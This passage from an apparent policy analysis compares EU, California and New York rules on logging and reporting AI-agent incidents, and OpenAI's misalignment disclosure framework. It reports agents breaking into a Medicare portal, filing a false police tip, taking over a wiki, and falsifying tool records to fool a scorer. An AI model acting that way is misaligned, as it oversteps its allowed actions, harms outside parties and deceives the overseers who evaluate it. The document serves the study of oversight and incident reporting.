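None of these logging duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Even after those dates, the duties wouldn't cover many of the agents in these cases. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their purpose, so a purchasing agent doesn't qualify just because it can do damage. The Act also exempts most testing before release, though not testing "in real world conditions". A developer and a regulator could disagree about whether an internal test on the live web falls under that exception.

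| Rule | What someone must keep | For how long | Who may see it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs, kept by the provider and the deployer | At least six months | Authorities, on a reasoned request to the provider | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Code of Practice | Information that a signatory gathers about serious incidents | At least five years | The EU's AI Office, through the signatory's reports | Applies to signatories now |
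| SB 53 | The full text of published documents that the developer has redacted | Five years | The law gives outsiders no right to see it | In force since January 2026 |

SB 53 does not require developers to log what agents do, and it would not stop a developer from deleting the transcript of a break-in the next day. A developer may redact trade secrets or security details from the documents it must publish, but it must keep the original text for five years.

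Illinois's audits could help with this if they cover the logs. An auditor who reads only a company's policies will learn that it has a monitoring system. To find out whether the system works, the auditor would have to pick some runs and check what the system recorded and whether anyone noticed the problems. OpenAI has voluntarily agreed to something similar. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company signed agreements in November 2026 with four outside assessors, who can get access to its monitoring systems, although OpenAI may request redactions.

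### What counts as an incident

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report such incidents, and Article 55 places a looser duty on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks.

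The California Legislature chose a narrower definition. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

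A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The fourth category is the only one that doesn't require harm. It excludes deception that occurs in tests designed to elicit it.

Some agents in OpenAI's July tests falsified tool records to fool its scorer, and those falsifications might fit that category. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion probably wouldn't apply. But someone would still have to show that the falsifications, which were small tests, revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's law, as amended, closely follows California's definitions, so the same question would arise under it.

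### Deadlines for an intrusion found on 11 August

OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June, and OpenAI discovered this on 11 August. The table shows calendar days from the discovery, as if each rule had applied.

| Rule | Time limit | Deadline | Days after the intrusion | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73, most serious incidents | 15 days from awareness | 26 August | 69 | National market surveillance authority |
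| Article 73, death | 10 days | 21 August | 64 | Same |
| Article 73, critical infrastructure | 2 days | 13 August | 56 | Same |
| AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | No fixed date | – | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days from awareness | 16 August | 59 | Same as Article 55 |
| SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | 26 August | 69 | California's Office of Emergency Services |
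| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 12 August | 55 | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 14 August | 57 | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Article 73 will have little effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk start to apply.

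OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 15 days after the latest date in the table. Under these rules, a company can file a first report before it has finished checking the facts. The AI Act allows an incomplete first report, the Code provides for later updates, and SB 53 lets a developer amend its report. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider investigating an incident must also inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

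But the Medicare intrusion probably wouldn't have met most of these definitions. A model looking up statistics isn't a high-risk system, so Article 73 wouldn't cover it. Nobody died, the portal held no personal information, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agent broke into somebody else's server, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that it deceived OpenAI, so the intrusion doesn't fit California's fourth category either. The same is true of New York's law.

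The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches comes closest to covering this incident. An AI model broke into a government server through a security flaw, which most people would call a cyberattack. OpenAI could argue that copying some settings and statistics from a public information site wasn't serious, or that EU authorities have no interest in an Australian server. The Code doesn't clearly settle either point.

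### Why a later search means a later deadline

All the fixed limits in the table run from when the developer knows about the incident. If the developer discovers an incident *d* days after it happens and then has *L* days to report it, the longest lawful delay is

d + L

The Medicare intrusion went undiscovered for 54 days. With California's 15-day limit, a report would have been due within 69 days of the intrusion. With New York's three-day limit, it would have been due within 57, which is 12 days sooner. If OpenAI had reviewed all its runs every week and caught the intrusion in the first review, it would have discovered it within seven days, and even California's limit would have required a report within 22 days.

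Each fixed deadline runs from discovery, so if OpenAI had found the intrusion a month later, the deadline would also have fallen a month later and OpenAI could still have met it. If OpenAI had never searched, it would have had nothing to report. A company that reads its logs carefully therefore takes on more reporting duties than one that ignores them.

It is also unclear when a company has "discovered" an incident that is waiting in a long queue of alerts. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. If a program flags 20,000 transcripts in one day and reviewers check 200 a day, they reach the last one after 100 days. If that transcript shows an incident and California's 15-day reporting period began with the flag, the company is already 85 days late. If the period begins when a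 person confirms the incident, the company still has 15 days to report. Governor Kathy Hochul's office described New York's reporting period as starting when a developer determines that an incident occurred, which sounds like the second reading.

SB 53 gives large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, some reason to look for critical safety incidents. They must publish a framework that explains how they identify and respond to these incidents, and they face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a part on detecting, investigating and externally reporting such incidents. If a company promised weekly log reviews in its framework and skipped them, California's attorney general could sue. But each company decides what to promise, and can comply more easily if it keeps its promises vague.

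Outsiders can check public promises more easily than private logs. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to. The group could see that nothing had appeared on the website, but it had no way to see whether anyone at OpenAI was reading the transcripts.

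California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general that their employer has broken the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report this internally. Their reports could expose a company that doesn't follow its own framework, but a company that never promised to read its logs may not break any rule by leaving them unread.

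A better reporting rule would add a second deadline that runs from the agent's action. For example, a law could require developers to screen every run with internet access within 14 days and report any confirmed intrusion within three days. The developer would then have had to report the Medicare intrusion of 18 June to Australia by 5 July. Screening costs money and produces false alarms, so the law might limit this duty to large developers.

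### Whether anyone must tell the affected party

None of the reporting duties in the table requires the developer to tell the organisation whose system the agent entered. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities, but the Act doesn't require it to tell the affected outsider.

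Under California's system, a victim might not learn of an incident even after it has been reported. The state can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The yearly summaries that start in 2027 will be anonymous, so a company whose server an agent had attacked might read one without recognising its own case.

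A victim can file a report because California's SB 53 requires a reporting channel that is open to the public as well as to developers. The form includes questions about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it was associated with a developer's internal use of a model. A supplier that is missing forty pumps couldn't answer either question. The state must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional.

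Data-protection law usually doesn't solve this problem. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation makes the organisation in charge of personal data responsible for reporting a breach. If an outside agent steals the data, that organisation is usually the victim, and it can report the breach only if it has noticed it.

The Trump administration has announced a requirement that goes further than these laws. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that on 9 October 2026, officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models. The state laws lack this duty. The requirement's effect depends on which law supports it and what happens to a company that ignores it.

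The announcement followed an incident that looks a lot like the pump case. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia and claimed it might have information about one. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but didn't clearly forbid filling in forms. Anthropic discovered this and other incidents in late September and told the police in the week of 9 October. Philadelphia's police called the delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

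At least 79 days passed between the tip and the notice, most of them before Anthropic knew there was anything to report. Even a duty to notify the police within 24 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay only slightly. One false tip also seems unlikely to meet the AI Act's or California's definition of an incident. But the police had good reason to want to know about it, because a detective could have wasted days on it.

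### OpenAI's misalignment reports

OpenAI made its most relevant commitment, to set rules for disclosing misalignment, after outsiders found one of its incidents. In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, so in this case the public record was enough to discover the activity and reconstruct much of it.

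OpenAI already knew about the wiki. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, the company said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already disclosed. OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into the Code's categories of security breaches and serious harm.

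On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on its models' unexpected behaviour. The voluntary framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, during training and testing as well as after release. An incident doesn't need to have caused harm or be part of a pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. This definition is much wider than California's, and the Medicare intrusion would clearly meet it.

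Any employee can flag a possible incident. Investigators then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether the public should hear about it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication | Date if counted from 11 August |
|---|---|---|---|
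| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days | 19 August |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days | 27 August |
| Larger investigation, or "slow track" | Complex, and may require notice to third parties | No fixed timetable | None |

Under this system, a public report on a model that hid a mistake in its own test might appear in just over a week, while a report on a break-in at another organisation would probably have no deadline. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare intrusion would almost certainly have gone on the slow track too.

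Giving the victim time to fix a flaw can justify delaying the public report, but not delaying private notice to the victim. The framework would be much stronger if it set a separate deadline for that notice.

OpenAI seems to regard the framework as a start. It says there is no industry-wide standard for these disclosures and plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. It is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

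Anthropic has set deadlines for a related problem, the disclosure of flaws that its models find in other people's software. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the wait before disclosure from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* adds that a flaw under active attack has a seven-day window, and that Anthropic will aim to contact an outside coordinator if a software maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days.

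These deadlines limit how long a flaw can stay secret after Anthropic has reported it, but not how long Anthropic can wait before telling a company that Claude has broken into its systems. Still, the policy sensibly has Anthropic tell the affected company first and then publish on a known date. If OpenAI had told Services Australia privately within 72 hours, by 14 August, and published 30 days later, the public would have heard on 13 September, 11 days earlier than it did.

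### Asking an EU court for the log

People in the EU who suffer harm may soon find it easier to get evidence under the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person doesn't have to be the customer.

Suppose a student in Lyon lets a friend use an AI assistant on her laptop, and the assistant deletes two years of the student's private recordings. She can show that the files existed that morning and that the assistant was running when they disappeared, but she can't see why it deleted them because the developer has the transcript.

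Under Article 9, she must first give the court enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". It must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which would help if the transcript ran to millions of words. Tamper-evident logs would suit such an order well because they allow selective disclosure.

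If the developer refuses, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. The developer can try to disprove this, but the student no longer has to prove the defect from records she can't get. She still has to prove that she lost the recordings and that the defect caused the loss, though the court will presume the causal link if the damage is typical of that kind of defect.

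Courts must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The Directive's recitals give a product without legally required logging as an example of breaking such a rule. Once Article 12 of the AI Act applies, the provider of a high-risk system without proper logs could therefore face a lawsuit as well as a fine.

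The disclosure rule is weak when a developer deleted the transcript before anyone complained. The developer can't disclose what it no longer has, and a court may not count that as a refusal. Article 10 partly addresses this problem. If the technical complexity of the case makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The student's timeline might be enough to show this, but her case would be stronger if the law had required the developer to keep the transcript.

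The Directive would help few of the victims in these cases. Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss of data they don't use professionally. Damage to property used only for work doesn't count. Hugging Face is a company and Services Australia is a government agency, so neither could claim. A developer can also avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market, which would protect it in many cases where an unreleased model caused harm during a test.

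The pump supplier doesn't qualify either, because it is a firm. It would have to bring an ordinary claim under national law, and in many European countries it would first have to describe fairly precisely the documents it wanted from the developer. It could do that with the confirmation number, once it knew which developer to sue.
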